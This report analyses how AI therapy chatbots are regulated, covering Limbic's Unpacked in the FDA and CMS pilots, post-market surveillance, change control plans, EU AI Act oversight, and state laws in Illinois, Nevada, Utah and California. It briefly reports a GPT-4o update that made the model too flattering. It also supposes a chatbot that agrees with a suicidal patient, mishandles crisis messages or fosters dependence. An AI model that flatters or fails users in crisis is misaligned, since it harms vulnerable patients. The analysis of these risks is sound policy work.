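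Limbic's version averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of therapists' competence, against 3.2 for the ordinary models, and it also scored higher than the human therapists. About three-quarters of its sessions scored above the threshold for the top tenth of human sessions. The researchers tested four underlying models, whose scores varied when the models worked alone but became more similar inside Limbic's software. This suggests that the scores depend largely on the software and that Limbic could change models without losing much quality.

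This is good evidence that the AI can conduct a competent session, but the study didn't test whether anyone's depression improved. Its volunteers each had a single session, whereas Unpacked offers a full course of treatment to Medicare patients with clinically significant symptoms. Limbic also analysed 19,674 conversations from 8,920 users of its existing products, most of whom used a well-being app. A language model scored these conversations for competence, and clinicians independently scored 128 of them, so these data are also about the quality of the conversation.

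Limbic's other research adds less evidence than its volume suggests. Chief executive Ross Harper told Fierce Healthcare that the company sent the FDA over 100 pages, including nine peer-reviewed clinical studies. But several of the company's papers concern Limbic Access, an intake tool. Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* reports that this tool cut waits by five days and saved nearly 13 minutes per assessment, but these results don't show whether AI therapy works.

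Limbic claims 23% fewer dropouts and a 21% increase in reliable recovery for Limbic Care, an earlier chatbot that patients used between sessions with a human therapist. In Unpacked, by contrast, the AI conducts the sessions and the clinician checks in between them.

### SonderMind's app

The SonderMind Adjunctive Care Application is a smartphone app for adults aged 22 and over with moderate depression or anxiety, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. Patients use it in addition to therapy or medication. MedTech Dive reports that it is not for people experiencing suicidality, manic episodes, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

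This is a more cautious design than Unpacked, because patients should already be getting treatment that doesn't depend on the app. How much that protects them depends on how often they see a clinician. A therapist who sees a patient weekly may notice a decline within days, but a patient on antidepressants may not see the prescriber for months.

SonderMind does not appear to have published what clinicians see of a patient's activity in the app, how often they look, or who responds in a crisis. Innolitics found little public information about the design of any studies behind the app. In a 2025 announcement about its AI tools, SonderMind emphasised encryption and compliance with privacy and information security standards, which protect patients' data but do not show whether the app relieves depression. The FDA may have seen better evidence in private, but the public case for the app rests mainly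 on the other treatment that patients receive.

### How much supervision can the payment buy?

For depression and anxiety, ACCESS pays up to $180 per patient in the first year and $90 a year after that, according to CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*. Limbic is waiving the patient's 20% share, so it can receive at most $144 in the first year. CMS withholds half of this until the year is over, and pays the withheld half in full only if at least half of the organisation's patients have met their targets and few have started similar care elsewhere.

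Suppose a clinician costs $60 an hour and a course of therapy has twelve sessions. The sessions last four hours in total, but $144 pays for only 2.4 hours of the clinician's time, even if the software and telephone calls cost nothing. On these figures, Limbic would lose money if clinicians listened to every session in full. But they could skim transcripts or read summaries instead, and Limbic might accept a loss to collect data for its FDA application.

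Harper acknowledges the pressure, telling Fierce Healthcare that the idea of using technology to lower costs is "almost baked into the payment rate". CMS requires organisations to stay in contact with patients, but doesn't specify the type or intensity of contact beyond what is clinically appropriate.

Limbic employs the supervising clinicians through its own medical group. This makes responsibility clearer than in the usual arrangement, where Vaidya reports that provider groups want makers to answer for their tools. But it means the clinicians who decide whether the AI needs closer supervision work for the company that has to pay for that supervision.

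### The dispute over early access

The first argument for the pilot is the shortage of therapists. Limbic says that 73% of providers across Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, can't accept new patients. An opinion article in KevinMD (2025) argues that for many older people the real choice is between an AI tool and nothing. The FDA also quotes Michelle Tarver, the head of its device centre, as saying that the pilot will produce the evidence from real use needed to make sure these technologies deliver.

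Evidence from real use can cover people whom trials often exclude, such as those who are old, isolated or have several illnesses, and ACCESS will reach many of them. Its data will also show whether patients keep answering the phone after the first month. If Unpacked works about as well as its transcripts suggest, each year spent waiting for a conventional trial would leave treatable people depressed.

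Robert Trestman, who chairs the American Psychiatric Association's council on healthcare systems and financing, agrees that there are too few therapists. But in *Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services to Launch Landmark ACCESS Program* (Rebernik, 2026), he objects that ACCESS "skips over the validation stage" and makes patients beta testers, typically without their knowledge. He also doubts that most of the companies are big enough to invest in proper oversight. Enhanced consent partly addresses patients' lack of knowledge, if they understand what they are agreeing to.

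The shortage is also a weaker argument for skipping a trial than it appears, because when a service can't treat everyone at once, drawing lots for places is fair and creates a comparison group with little disadvantage to patients.

The blog post *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (Yesil Science, 2026) reports a further criticism, that companies largely define their own safety boundaries. This is partly right, because makers propose the intended use, the risk plan and the performance goals, but the FDA reviews them and can turn a maker away. The exclusions suggest the agency didn't impose a common standard. SonderMind excludes people with mania or PTSD, while Innolitics' list of exclusions for Unpacked includes neither, although Unpacked relies much more on AI. There may be good clinical reasons for the difference, but outsiders can't judge them without seeing the risk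 plans.

### The data that would decide it

On 21 August 2026, Becker's Behavioral Health counted four participants out of a planned maximum of 40. The other two were Dexcom, with a glucose programme, and Cadence, with a blood pressure tool. No later participants or results appear to have been announced by early December.

It is too early for much outcome data on Unpacked. ACCESS organisations report symptom scores roughly every three months, so a patient who started Unpacked on its first day would have a second score due between early November and mid-December. CMS will judge that patient's outcome on a final score, which Limbic can submit from late February 2027. CMS will count the patient as a success if they have improved by then, even if they later relapse. It counts patients who drop out as failures, a strict and sensible rule.

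Improvement alone won't show that Unpacked works. Trestman points out that depression often lifts without treatment within the period that ACCESS measures. Robert Longyear, a health policy consultant, told Rebernik that people who sign up may also be unusually active in looking after their health. CMS plans to randomly assign about 10% of first-year patients to a control group that receives ordinary Medicare care, which would partly address this.

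That group may be too small to show whether a single product works. Suppose 1,000 people apply for Unpacked and 100 of them go into the control group. If 55% of treated patients improve and 45% of the controls do, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 20 percentage points, so Unpacked could have a large effect or none. CMS would also need depression scores from the controls, who have no ACCESS organisation to collect them.

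CMS will publish each organisation's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were. These results should be informative about Limbic if Unpacked is the only behavioural health treatment it offers under ACCESS. They would be less informative about SonderMind's app, because an organisation's results would also reflect the therapy and medication.

To judge the supervision, outsiders would need figures that neither the FDA nor CMS has promised to publish:

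- the number of patients per clinician, and the share of sessions that clinicians review;
- the time between a safety alert and a conversation with a person, including at night;
- the number of dangerous statements that reviewers find in sessions without an alert;
- how often clinicians change the treatment or take it over.

How often clinicians step in could change what good results mean. Suppose 60% of patients improve. If clinicians stepped in with one patient in 50, most of the improvement would be due to the AI, and the FDA could reasonably consider lighter supervision. If they stepped in with one patient in three, the results would support authorising Unpacked only with that much supervision, and Limbic would need new evidence before giving each clinician more patients.

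## What must be monitored after release?

Companies in the TEMPO pilot report to the FDA on terms they agree with the agency. Makers of authorised devices have a legal duty to watch for harm for as long as people use the product. This duty matters a great deal for therapy chatbots, because the version patients use in the second year after release may behave differently from the one in the trial.

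Differences that appear after release often come from the maker. Crowell & Moring notes that a generative AI device can change through its prompts, guardrails or user interface as well as its model. Editing one instruction to make a chatbot warmer may also make it slower to challenge a hopeless thought. Patients can cause differences too, if people with mild depression tell friends with bipolar disorder about the app, or start asking it about their medication. The product's use then drifts from its intended purpose even though the software hasn't changed.

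### Surveillance under UK and EU device law

Post-market surveillance means that a device's maker keeps collecting and analyzing information about the device while it is in use. The EU Medical Device Regulation requires makers to plan this before sale, gather data actively rather than wait for complaints, and use the results to update their risk files and instructions. For example, the maker of a depression chatbot might survey people who stop using it and check how many of the patients the chatbot flagged reached a person.

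In the EU, the device class determines how often the maker reports on safety and who reads the report. The maker of a class IIa device must update its safety report at least every two years and make it available to the independent assessor. For classes IIb and III, the interval is one year. The maker of a class I device writes a simpler report, which the authorities see only if they ask.

On 16 June 2025, Great Britain tightened its rules for monitoring medical devices after release, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's rules. The British rules also tie the type of report to the device class. If a company certifies its own treatment chatbot in class I, no outside assessor checks the chatbot before release, and under these rules none reads the company's findings afterwards.

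From August 2028, the AI Act will also require a monitoring plan for high-risk devices, but makers may include it in their existing plan.

### Reporting serious incidents

In both Great Britain and the EU, makers must report a serious incident to the regulator within 15 days of learning of it, without waiting for the next periodic report. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and two days for a serious threat to public health.

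Under the MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements*, a maker must also report near misses, meaning incidents that might lead to death or serious deterioration if they happened again. Suppose a chatbot answers a suicidal message with a breathing exercise, and the patient's sister happens to call an ambulance in time. The maker would have to report this even if the patient recovered fully.

Patients, carers and professionals in the UK can report problems with medicines and devices through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. In the US, anyone can report voluntarily to the FDA through MedWatch. US device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, usually within 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused, but doctors' offices are exempt. These rules therefore don't require a psychiatrist in private practice to report that a chatbot has harmed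 a patient.

The American definition of a serious injury also fits psychological harm poorly. It covers injuries that are life-threatening, that cause permanent impairment, or that need medical treatment to prevent permanent impairment. A suicide attempt would normally qualify, but it is much less clear whether two months of worsening delusions would qualify if the patient recovered without treatment.

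### What counts as harm from therapy software?

Software mostly harms people indirectly, through what they or their clinicians do or fail to do because of it. The AI Standards Hub's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents*, which summarises an earlier version of the MHRA's advice, lists misdiagnosis, delayed treatment and lack of treatment as examples of such harm.

The MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) describes new examples of adverse events in mental health, which the agency developed with clinicians, researchers and people who have experienced mental illness. They include a chatbot that enables suicidal thoughts or delusions, an AI assessment that leads to the wrong treatment, and a virtual reality system that malfunctions and worsens the patient's symptoms.

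A missed crisis is easy to judge because a patient who needed help got none. Worsening symptoms are harder to judge because people with depression often get worse for reasons unrelated to the product. An expert panel led by Taher asked regulators to reassess short-term worsening and called for better data on adverse events and fuller use of the Yellow Card scheme.

Dependence on the chatbot is the biggest omission. It builds up slowly without any malfunction, and the patient may be happy with the product. A company could even count it as success, since a patient who talks to the chatbot for three hours a day looks like an engaged customer. The MHRA could add an example, such as someone who stops seeing friends or gives up human therapy to spend more time with a chatbot.

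### Why so few people report

A 2023 review cited by the MHRA found that only 26% of trials of digital mental health products reported adverse events in the main publication of their results. Those that did were inconsistent in how they judged whether an event was serious and whether the product had caused it.

Most users of mental health apps would not report harm even if they suspected it, according to a 2025 study for the MHRA. The research firm Woodnewton ran focus groups and interviews with 200 people: 131 adults who used or might use such products, 39 teenagers and 30 professionals. Many users saw no risk in the apps and said they would just stop using one that didn't work. Those who wouldn't report harm didn't know how, expected it to make no difference, or thought it would be too hard while they were struggling with their mental health. Few participants had heard of the Yellow Card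 scheme, and nobody, including the health professionals, thought of it unprompted as the place to report a harmful app.

Woodnewton divides reporting harm into four steps. A person has to understand that the product could cause harm, recognise that it has done so, know where to report it, and feel confident and motivated enough to do it. If only half of the people who reached each step completed it, about 6 in 100 harmed people would file a report. The last step is especially weak because a Yellow Card report brings no compensation, treatment or support, and people file one mainly to protect others.

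Participants suggested telling users about risks and reporting when they sign up, then asking them at intervals whether the app is causing problems, with a link to Yellow Card for bad experiences. They wanted one channel for both praise and complaints. Users were more willing to speak up if a professional had recommended the product, and would probably tell that professional directly. A clinic that prescribes a chatbot could therefore learn a lot by asking about it at each appointment.

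So far the MHRA has edited the Yellow Card website to make clear that it accepts reports about mental health technology, and has published learning materials with NHS England for the public and for professionals. These measures mostly help people who are already looking for somewhere to report. Links inside the apps would reach many more people, but makers have little reason to add them voluntarily, because extra reports could make their product look more dangerous than a competitor's.

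### The second phase of the MHRA's programme

The MHRA and NICE are running the second phase of their mental health technology programme from May 2026 to autumn 2028, with £2 million from Wellcome, a charity that funds health research. The main addition is an "AI airlock" for mental health products, which the MHRA describes as a regulatory sandbox where companies can test new tools with the regulator before wider use in the NHS. In a later description, the MHRA (2026) puts more emphasis on testing evaluation methods, with NICE and a network of experts taking part.

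The agencies also want better evidence for products on the UK market, and are exploring when Britain could rely on other countries' regulatory decisions. The MHRA has started a "community of practice", a series of meetings where developers can discuss common problems, including how to monitor products after release. The published aims do not include compulsory reporting links in apps. The airlock could still help if companies use it to test ways of finding harm that patients don't report.

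### Agreeing updates in advance

In the United States, a maker usually needs new FDA authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker agree some of these changes with the FDA beforehand. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The agency reissued this guidance in August 2025. It applies to all three main routes to authorisation (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

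Suppose the FDA had authorised the depression chatbot. Its crisis detector catches 90% of conversations with suicidal intent and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The maker wants to retrain the detector on new conversations to reduce false alarms. The maker's plan could require the retrained detector to lower the false alarm rate to 3% and still catch at least 88% of conversations with suicidal intent. In 10,000 conversations, 200 of them with suicidal intent, false alarms would fall from 490 to 294.

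If the new detector passes the agreed tests, the maker can release it without a new submission but must document the change, update the label and tell users. If the detector fails, the maker must not release it. The test would need far more than 200 suicidal conversations, because 200 could not rule out a two-point loss.

If the maker found that the retrained detector could also predict which patients will become suicidal next week, it would need a new submission before offering this as a feature, because the plan covered only the detection of present danger. It would also need a new submission before having the chatbot diagnose depression.

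These examples are analogies, since none of the FDA's own examples involves a chatbot. The closest is an alarm for intensive care patients. Under the plan, its maker may retrain it to cut false alarms, but needs a new submission to claim that it predicts a patient's decline.

The maker also has to follow the agreed method exactly. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, but judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in its plan. The company probably needs a new submission, even though the plan included the change. A chatbot maker could also need one if its plan said that psychiatrists would label the test conversations and it later used a language model instead.

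The agency wants makers to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version, because small losses could otherwise add up. If each update were allowed to lose two percentage points of sensitivity compared with the one before, five updates could lower the detector's sensitivity from 90% to 80% even though each one passed its test.

Change control plans suit a crisis detector much better than they suit the chatbot's conversation. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can verify. "Fewer false alarms" fits well, but "more empathetic replies" does not, unless the maker can define a score for empathy and show that raising it doesn't make the replies less honest.

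*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University studied AI devices and found that most companies don't use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). The researchers called this a missed opportunity.

### When the supplier changes the model

If a product runs on another company's foundation model, its maker may not decide when the product changes, although a change control plan is based on the assumption that it does.

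In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company acknowledged that its tests before release had missed the problem. A similar update to the model behind a therapy chatbot could make the chatbot agree with a patient who says that everyone would be better off without them, and the supplier might notice only a small change in tone.

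A stricter model can also harm patients. Hall Render notes that the underlying model may influence what a device refuses to discuss. If the model's supplier tightened its rules on self-harm, the device might refuse to discuss it with a patient who had finally mentioned it.

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how makers should detect and respond to such changes. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. A contract could give the maker notice of updates and let it stay on a fixed version for a time. As a technical control, Innolitics has proposed running the same tests every night, so that an unannounced change shows up by morning. For a chatbot, this would cost little and catch many sudden changes, though any scripted test has limits.

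According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options for handling a change range from a note in the maker's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Prior authorisation would be hard to fit into a model supplier's schedule. The maker has to test the new model before applying, and the FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers. If the supplier retires the old version after three months' notice, the maker may have to choose between running an unauthorised version and switching the service off.

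The paper also suggests voluntary master files for foundation models. A supplier would give the FDA confidential information about its model and could then permit a device maker to refer to it in an application. Innolitics lists what the agency would like to see, including the origin of the training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different groups of patients, and commitments to announce updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials reports that the device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective.

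For a therapy company, the commitment to announce updates would be the most useful part. But because the file is confidential, the FDA's reviewers would see it while the company building on the model might not, so the company would still need the same promise in its contract. Few suppliers are likely to take part anyway. The FDA acknowledges in its question that they have limited incentive to disclose such information, and a small therapy company is unlikely to be an important enough customer to change that.

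### Can strong monitoring make up for weaker evidence?

The discussion paper describes three ways to monitor a generative AI device after release. The maker could repeat the benchmark tests done before sale, independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations, and software could check for gradual changes in performance. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this supervision and how to divide the work among makers, clinicians and health institutions.

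If this monitoring were good enough, the FDA might accept more uncertainty when it authorises a product. Innolitics strongly supports the idea, which its author put to the agency's advisers in November 2024. He argues that a trial tests one version on one group of people, while monitoring can find unpredictable failures, and that the cost of trials can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. His firm has an interest in the outcome because it sells help with such monitoring and with FDA applications, but he is right that trial results soon become outdated when the product keeps changing.

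Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with it. Existing guidance already allows some remaining questions about effectiveness to be answered with data collected after sale, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. She adds that some of the proposed controls after sale may need new legal powers.

Whether it is sensible to accept less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterwards depends on what remains uncertain. Suppose a chatbot causes one additional suicide attempt for every 1,000 users. A trial of 300 people would probably miss this, but 100,000 users would have about 100 additional attempts, which monitoring could in principle detect.

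In practice, the maker might not detect the harm. If only 6% of the 100 extra suicide attempts led to a report, the maker would hear of six, and would also have to tell them apart from attempts that would have happened anyway. If one user in 100 would have attempted suicide even without the chatbot, the total would rise from about 1,000 to 1,100, and nobody could detect that increase without nearly complete records and a comparable group of people who didn't use the chatbot.

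A comparison group is just as necessary to show that the therapy works. Monitoring could therefore reasonably replace some testing of rare failures and later updates if the maker actively looks for harm, but it is a poor replacement for a controlled trial of the treatment. Another reason to run that trial before release is that withdrawing a chatbot can itself cause harm once thousands of patients rely on it.

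### When a product disappears

Woebot, an early therapy chatbot app, shut down on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that it closed largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorisation. Because the app had never been authorised, device law offered its users little protection when it closed.

Companies with authorised products can also fail. Pear Therapeutics, whose FDA-authorised apps treated addiction and insomnia, filed for bankruptcy in April 2023 and dismissed most of its staff. Other companies bought the apps. The authorisations probably made the apps more attractive to buyers, but patients had no guarantee that anyone would buy them.

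Patients may lose a chatbot they are attached to when its underlying model changes, even if the product stays available. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that it brought the model back for paying customers within days. A patient whose therapy chatbot moved to a new model might likewise feel that their therapist had been replaced without warning.

The EU has the clearest rule on withdrawal. Since January 2025, a maker that expects to stop supplying a device must normally give six months' notice if stopping could foreseeably cause serious harm. It must tell the authorities and the health institutions, professionals and distributors that it supplies directly. The rule does not mention patients, so someone who downloaded a depression app without a clinician might hear nothing. The American notice requirement is much narrower and concerns devices that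 matter in public health emergencies.

In England, DCB0160, the NHS safety standard for organisations that adopt health software, also covers taking the software out of service. A clinic that offers a chatbot should therefore assess what will happen to its patients when the chatbot is withdrawn. The clinic could keep a list of who uses it, arrange other care for those at highest risk, and make sure that each patient has a copy of any crisis plan stored in the app.

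A bankrupt company is unlikely to have the money to keep its service and crisis alerts running while patients move elsewhere. An insurer or health service could therefore require the maker, by contract, to set aside enough money in advance to cover a few months of operation.

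## What does the law say a human must do?

Medical device law requires makers to control risks but mostly lets them decide where to involve people. Other laws are more specific. The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it, and several US states reserve parts of therapy for licensed professionals.

A company could meet the EU requirement with a chatbot that treats patients by itself, as long as trained staff can follow what it does and stop it. The same chatbot would be illegal in Illinois, even with people monitoring it.

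### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
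- intervene while it is running, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

Some of these abilities are harder to provide for a therapy chatbot than for most software. A clinician can reject a suggested diagnosis before it affects anyone, but can't undo a chatbot message that a patient has already read. Stopping the chatbot can also be dangerous, for example if the screen goes blank just after a patient has admitted wanting to die. A safe state would probably have to include a crisis number on the screen and an alert to staff.

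The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and the setting where people use it. Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a clinic, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article specifies how many people that takes, how fast they must respond or what training they need. Article 14 sets a number only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. If a clinic gave a chatbot to 500 patients and had one nurse read its alerts on weekday mornings, a regulator could object that this was too little oversight for the risk of suicide, but the clinic would have had no figure to check its plan against.

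The duty on automation bias is also weak. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, and might argue that a warning in the manual is enough. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, has published a guideline on applying Article 14, and the European standards still being prepared may add detail. The duty will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, so regulators have some time to settle these questions.

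### Illinois, Nevada and Utah

Three US states passed laws on AI therapy in 2025. Illinois restricts who may conduct therapy, Nevada restricts what AI makers may claim and build, and Utah lets companies offer mental health chatbots under certain conditions.

The Illinois law HB 1806, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to conduct therapy. They may use AI only for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, and supplementary support, such as keeping records, drafting therapy notes and finding referrals. They remain fully responsible for the result, and need the client's written consent before using AI on a recorded or transcribed session.

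In Illinois, AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it, but it may not hold a therapeutic conversation with a client, even with review. The law defines therapeutic communication broadly, to include offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. It also bars professionals from using AI to detect emotions or mental states. Using a note-writing tool that flagged a client as possibly suicidal would arguably break that rule, even if the flag led the therapist to call the client in time.

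Under Nevada's AB 406, which took effect in July 2025, a company may not claim that its AI can provide professional mental health care, or program the AI to call itself a therapist. It also may not supply a system that it has specifically programmed to do work that would count as professional care if a person did it. The word "specifically" probably excludes general-purpose assistants that people use for therapy but that were not designed for it. Clinicians may use AI for administrative tasks but not in direct care. Public schools may not use it to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists or social workers.

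Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, applies to generative AI chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist. It covers such a chatbot if its maker says it can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe it can. A maker that does not state its product's purpose may therefore still have to comply, whereas medical device law depends much more on the maker's claims.

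The chatbot must tell users that it is AI before they first use it, again if they return after more than seven days, and whenever they ask. The company may not sell users' conversations or use them to target advertising for other products.

| | Illinois (HB 1806) | Nevada (AB 406) | Utah (HB 452) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties of companies | Offer therapy only if a licensed professional conducts it | Make no claim to provide professional care, and supply no AI specifically programmed to provide it | Disclose that the chatbot is AI, protect users' data and label advertisements |
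| Duties of clinicians | Use AI only for administrative and supplementary support | Use AI only for administrative tasks, and check the results | None specific to AI in this law |
| Main exceptions | Religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy | Self-help materials that don't claim to be professional care, and administrative tools for clinicians | Scripted tools such as guided meditations, and tools that only connect users with a human therapist |
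| Penalties | Up to $10,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 per violation for companies; professional discipline for clinicians | Administrative fines of up to $2,500 per violation |
| Enforcer | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | Division of Public and Behavioral Health, and licensing boards | Division of Consumer Protection |

Utah also offers makers a defence in some legal actions over what a chatbot does. To use it, a maker must write a safety policy, file it with the state, follow it and keep records of the chatbot's development. The policy must explain how licensed therapists take part in developing and reviewing the chatbot, how the chatbot responds in real time when someone is in acute danger, and how the maker puts users' safety ahead of engagement and profit.

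This is the closest any of the three laws comes to the risk management in ISO 14971. The maker's tests must aim to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk to users than therapy with a licensed professional. Few companies could prove that their chatbot meets this standard, because serious harm is too rare for most trials to measure and nobody has a precise rate of such harm for human therapists.

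The defence is optional, and filing a policy does not mean the state has tested the product. Utah's law calls for people to be involved in design and review but does not require anyone to be available during a conversation.

### The states that followed in 2026

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (Jacqueline So, 2026) lists the same states except Nevada. It adds Illinois to an earlier list of five states that acted in 2026, which seems to be why Nevada is missing. It also calls Illinois the first state to ban AI in therapy, although Nevada's restrictions took effect a month before the governor of Illinois signed HB 1806. Utah is on neither list because it permits the chatbots.

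A company or clinic cannot tell from the word "ban" what it may do in any of these states, because a law may restrict advertising, the product itself or the clinician's use of it. A company that stopped calling its chatbot a therapist might satisfy a rule about claims, but it would still break the Illinois law if it kept offering therapy. A national company also needs to know whether each state exempts products the FDA has authorised. Illinois does not, so a therapist there could not let even an authorised chatbot talk with clients about their problems.

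### Crisis duties for companion chatbots

New York and California also regulate companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Operators in both states must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and must refer those users to a crisis service. New York's law has applied since November 2025 and California's SB 243 since January 2026. Neither law requires human oversight, so no employee has to check whether the user contacted the crisis service.

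California gives users more ways to hold operators to account. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026). From July 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The number of referrals alone won't show whether the protocol works, because a company could refer many users to a helpline and still help few of them.

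Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) explains that chatbot operators must disclose the use of AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. Advocates expect disputes over that standard. But the chief executive of Headspace, which has a mental health chatbot called Ebb, thought the law struck a reasonable balance and might raise standards at companies without proper protocols.

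In September 2026 California added protections for minors in SB 1119. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that companion chatbot operators will need independent child safety audits. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or a parent acting for the child, will be able to sue.

### California's SB 903

Senator Steve Padilla, who also wrote SB 243, introduced a bill on AI therapy in January 2026. He modelled it on the Illinois law, according to the Medical Board of California. The final version, which CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) summarises, would have:

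- limited AI to administrative and supplementary support in psychotherapy;
- banned companies from advertising psychotherapy that companion chatbots provide;
- required consent before anyone used AI to record or transcribe sessions, or to screen people for therapy;
- stopped AI from making therapeutic decisions or detecting emotions, among other things, unless a licensed professional reviewed and approved this;
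- given enforcement to the professional licensing boards and other agencies.

The June version of the bill also made therapists responsible for complying with the rules when they chose an AI tool independently. If the employer had required or authorised the tool, the employer had to make sure that its deployment complied, while the therapist still had to use it in a clinically appropriate way. This division is sensible because a therapist in a large hospital group may have no say over the software and no way to inspect it.

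Associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers sponsored SB 903 together with the National Union of Healthcare Workers. They argued that AI lacks a clinician's training and accountability, and misses subtle cues. Senator Steve Padilla says in his office's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots* that AI can be a tool for professionals but "cannot be the professional itself". According to So, the union had also complained to state regulators that the health provider Kaiser Permanente was using an algorithm in mental health triage.

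The opponents included the technology industry group TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, the telehealth company Teladoc, and the state's hospital and medical associations. TechNet mainly objected that the bill put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of screening tools in a state short of clinicians. The hospital and medical associations added that licensing law already prohibits AI from delivering psychotherapy, so a new ban would be redundant and might have unintended effects.

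Teladoc pointed out that an early version of SB 903 conflicted with SB 243. SB 243 requires chatbots to respond to suicidal thoughts, which they must first detect, but SB 903 prohibited detecting mental states. In July Padilla agreed to allow detection and several other uses if a licensed professional reviewed and approved them. This exception would work if a professional could approve a crisis detector in advance, but not if each alert needed separate approval, because the detector has to act within seconds, often at night.

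Despite these objections, the bill passed its final votes 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. The legislature's two-year session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

### The veto and AB 1979

Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, describes the governor's objections to the bill. The governor considered its restrictions too broad, particularly the requirement that professionals directly approve routine screening decisions. He invited further work on protecting professional judgement without all of the bill's requirements.

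The objection about screening has some merit. If a county service receives 1,000 intake questionnaires a month and a clinician needs five minutes to approve each result, the approvals take 83 hours, about half of a full-time job, which the clinician could otherwise spend treating people.

Someone the software wrongly marks as urgent takes up an appointment, but someone it wrongly sends to the back of the queue may come to harm before anyone sees them. A narrower bill could therefore require approval only when the software assigns low urgency or turns someone away. If that happened with 300 of the 1,000 people, the clinician would need 25 hours.

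Newsom signed a different bill, AB 1979, which prohibits AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals. It also requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when software informs care, and it brings healthcare chatbots under the state's medical confidentiality law. Unlike SB 903, it does not list tasks for which AI needs approval.

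He also vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation when they override decision support software. According to Nonalgorithmic, he objected that the bill would have required the state's Labor Commissioner to decide questions about clinical standards. Bihorac worries that a clinician may have the authority to disagree with an algorithm but be unable to exercise that authority safely. A therapist who keeps overriding a triage tool the hospital bought may slow admissions and annoy a manager. AB 1979 may help if "reasonable steps" come to include protecting that therapist, but the law's general wording leaves this uncertain.

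### A clinic that offers a chatbot between sessions

The differences between these laws are easier to see in a single case. A therapist's clinic offers a generative AI chatbot to its clients, who each see the therapist weekly. Between sessions, the chatbot helps the client practise an exercise and responds if the client feels anxious at night. The therapist receives a weekly summary, and an alert if the client seems to be in danger.

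In Illinois, this service would be illegal even with the weekly meetings and alerts, because the therapist would be allowing AI to communicate therapeutically with clients. The clinic could still use AI to send appointment reminders and draft notes, or give clients a fixed worksheet.

In Nevada, the clinic would be violating AB 406, which prohibits using AI in direct care. The chatbot's maker would probably also be breaking the law if it had programmed the chatbot specifically to provide therapy.

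Utah would allow the service. The chatbot would have to identify itself as AI, and its maker would have to follow the rules on data and advertising. HB 452 doesn't require the therapist to read the summaries or answer the alerts, although ignoring an alert could still lead to a malpractice claim or professional discipline.

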